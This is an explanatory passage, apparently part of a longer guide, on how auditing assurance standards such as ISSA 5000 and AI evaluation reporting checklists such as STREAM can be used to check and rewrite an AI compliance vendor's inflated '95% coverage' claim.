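Accountants give verdicts at two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance, the stronger, is what an audit of financial statements provides. The practitioner gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that a company's report is "fairly presented, in all material respects". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" otherwise. Both wordings come from *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), model reports by the staff of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international audit standards.

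Neither strength of assurance has a number attached. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, and limited assurance as substantially lower. The sampling example shows how weak the negative wording can be. A checker who drew ten requirements and found no failures could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention, but a vendor with six gaps would pass that test 52% of the time. A reader who sees only "independently assured" can't tell which level of assurance the checker gave.

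Practitioners also have standard wordings for reports they can't fully accept, and these match the verdicts above fairly well. They give a qualified conclusion when they accept the report "except for" a named matter, an adverse conclusion when they reject the report as a whole, and a disclaimer, instead of a conclusion, when the evidence is insufficient.

### What ISSA 5000 requires

ISSA 5000, the board's standard for assurance on sustainability reports, takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. By September, 24 jurisdictions had adopted it or a local equivalent, according to the IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000*, and the European Commission was preparing a limited-assurance standard based on it.

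The full text, which Malaysia's accountancy body published as *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), imposes duties before, during and after the work:

- Before accepting, the practitioner must establish that the criteria, the benchmarks for judging the report, are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that readers will be able to see them.
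- If the client restricts the work so much that the practitioner expects to end with a disclaimer, the practitioner must normally refuse it.
- The practitioner must weigh evidence that contradicts the report as well as evidence that supports it, and may not relax because the managers were honest in the past.
- Managers must confirm in writing that they have handed over all relevant information. If they won't, the practitioner must disclaim a conclusion or withdraw.
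- The finished report must identify the information it covers, the criteria, the period and the level of assurance. A limited assurance report must also summarise the work, so that readers can judge how much it was worth.

The vendor's 95% claim would probably fail at the first step. The criterion isn't understandable because "covered" has no definition, so a practitioner would have to ask the vendor for one before starting.

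### Whether AI claims have an equivalent

ISSA 5000 does not apply to AI claims, and no comparable standard has become established for them. The board's older general standard, ISAE 3000, still covers assurance on other non-financial information, so an accountant could in principle use it for a coverage claim. The criteria are again the difficulty, because an accountant can check "36 of 120 passed this test" but has no agreed benchmark for "the risk is low".

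*Frontier AI Auditing* is the closest attempt at an equivalent. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, though they counted one of METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic among the first audits at their lowest level. In their example of a conclusion at that level, which has the limited form, the auditor "found no evidence" in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the second level, the auditor states positively that it reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

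Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. Few vendors of compliance tools could pay that, so their buyers will mostly depend on smaller checks. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype framework for assessing both how a team built a system and what the system does, but the framework has had only early testing.

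### The 95% claim, rewritten

The vendor could replace "95% coverage" with a statement that a stranger can check. The details that earlier sections left open are invented here:

> The 2025 edition of the framework has 120 requirements. As of 1 December 2026, version 4.2 had passed a test for 36 of them in its default settings, including 2 of the 12 most serious. Another 6 have controls in use, but 4 of those failed their latest test and we last tested the other 2 on version 4.1. For 18 we have a control but no records that it works, for 35 only a document, and for 5 nothing. We excluded 20 because 8 do not apply to our product and the customer is responsible for the other 12. Our staff ran the tests. An outside firm chose 20 of the 36 passed tests at random and repeated them, and all 20 passed again. This statement expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if we change the model, the default settings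 or any of these controls.

The counts add up to 120, so every requirement is accounted for. The vendor should also publish the list of requirements with the status of each, so that anyone can pick one and ask for its record. The outside firm repeated 20 of the 36 passed tests without a failure, so we can be 95% confident that no more than three of the 36 would fail if all were repeated. On a slide, where the full statement won't fit, the vendor can write "36 of 120 requirements tested and passed, version 4.2, December 2026" and link to the rest.

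A vendor that reports the honest figure may lose sales to a competitor that claims 95%. The vendor can limit the losses by showing the same breakdown for the requirements the buyer cares about most, and by suggesting that the buyer ask the competitor for its breakdown.

### How this compares with reporting standards for AI evaluations

Researchers have written similar rules for individual safety tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a 28-item checklist, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. The checklist covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every item for a badly designed test.

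| Element | Rewritten claim | STREAM's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Set | 120 requirements, 2025 edition | Number and type of test questions |
| Exclusions | 20, with reasons | No item on tests the developer left out |
| Evidence levels | A count for each level | Not applicable, since every result is a test |
| Version and settings | Version 4.2, defaults | Exact model version and the safeguards switched on |
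| Date | 1 December 2026 | No item |
| Tester | Staff, then an outside firm | Who or what graded the answers, and how |
| Failures found | Four | Scores, their uncertainty, and what would have disproved the conclusion |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027 | No item, but it asks for predictions of near-term performance |

As in STREAM, the rewritten claim should state what would have disproved the conclusion, because a vendor that names its failure conditions beforehand can't change them later. STREAM also has a sensible rule for details that would be dangerous to publish. The developer shows them to an independent body and publishes that body's statement.

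*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed to meet the same seven items, including the one on what would disprove a conclusion.

One of their examples shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no increase in risk. OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks a single correct answer. On the version the test's makers recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The makers published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it. But a reader of the report could not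 have known how much the comparison depended on the format.

Later work has widened the scope. *Evaluation Cards* goes beyond a checklist by automatically marking published results for reproducibility, completeness, origin and comparability, with separate views for researchers and other readers. In February 2026, NIST (2026) reported that its AI centre had released draft practices for automated benchmark tests for public comment. In July, an international network of government AI institutes published guidance for outside evaluators who run automated tests (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). Another standard, AEF-1, fills the gap in information about the tester by requiring evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

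All of these are about testing AI systems. None includes guidance on how a vendor should report its coverage of a law or a list of risks, so a buyer who wants the breakdown above will have to ask for it.

### The cost of being wrong

A wrong accusation can cost a small vendor its contracts, and a wrong clearance can leave the vendor's customers exposed. The checker can weigh the two by setting a threshold, and should accuse only if the chance that the claim is inflated exceeds

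cost of a wrong accusation ÷ (cost of a wrong accusation + cost of missing an inflated claim)

If a wrong public accusation would do nine times as much harm as missing an inflated claim, the threshold for accusing is 90%. The 97% estimate passes, and the 80% estimate from overlapping evidence does not. For a buyer privately choosing between two similar products, a bad purchase would do much more harm than going elsewhere. The buyer's threshold might therefore be 10%, and the original 47% would be reason enough to walk away or demand more evidence.

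### The vendor's right to reply

The vendor should see the findings before anyone else. Under ISSA 5000, practitioners must tell managers about every misstatement that isn't trivial and ask them to correct it. If the managers refuse, practitioners must find out why and take the reason into account. Before finalising their assessments, Reed and colleagues sent them to the three companies' safety teams and considered objections.

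A vendor's reply can change the verdict. Suppose the vendor shows that one of the three failures happened because the checker had the wrong settings. Two failures in ten draws have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, so the chance that the claim is inflated drops from 97% to 59%. The checker could no longer write "contradicted" and would have to draw more requirements.

The vendor will dispute only the failures. The checker should therefore re-examine some of the seven passes as carefully as the disputed failure, to avoid correcting errors only in the vendor's favor.

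Before publishing the verdict, the checker should send the vendor the requirement, settings, date and evidence for each failure. Two weeks is usually enough for a reply. The checker should publish the vendor's reply, or a fair summary of it, with the verdict, but the vendor shouldn't have a veto. If the vendor fixes a control in the meantime, the report should give both the original failure and the later pass, with their dates.

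### When to repeat the check

A verdict needs an expiry date for the same reasons the claim does. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the review schedule to how fast each thing changes. Governance and security practices might need a deep review once or twice a year, with a separate review after a new release or an incident. Settings and behaviour that change daily need automatic monitoring. They also suggest that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes materially, but they acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system must be to count as material.

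A practical rule for buyers is to repeat the check when the vendor changes the model or the defaults, when a new edition of the framework comes out, after any relevant incident, and otherwise every year. If little has changed, the repeat can be small, for example the three requirements that failed last time and ten new random draws. If the checker learns that a published verdict was already wrong when it was issued, they should correct it without waiting for the next round.
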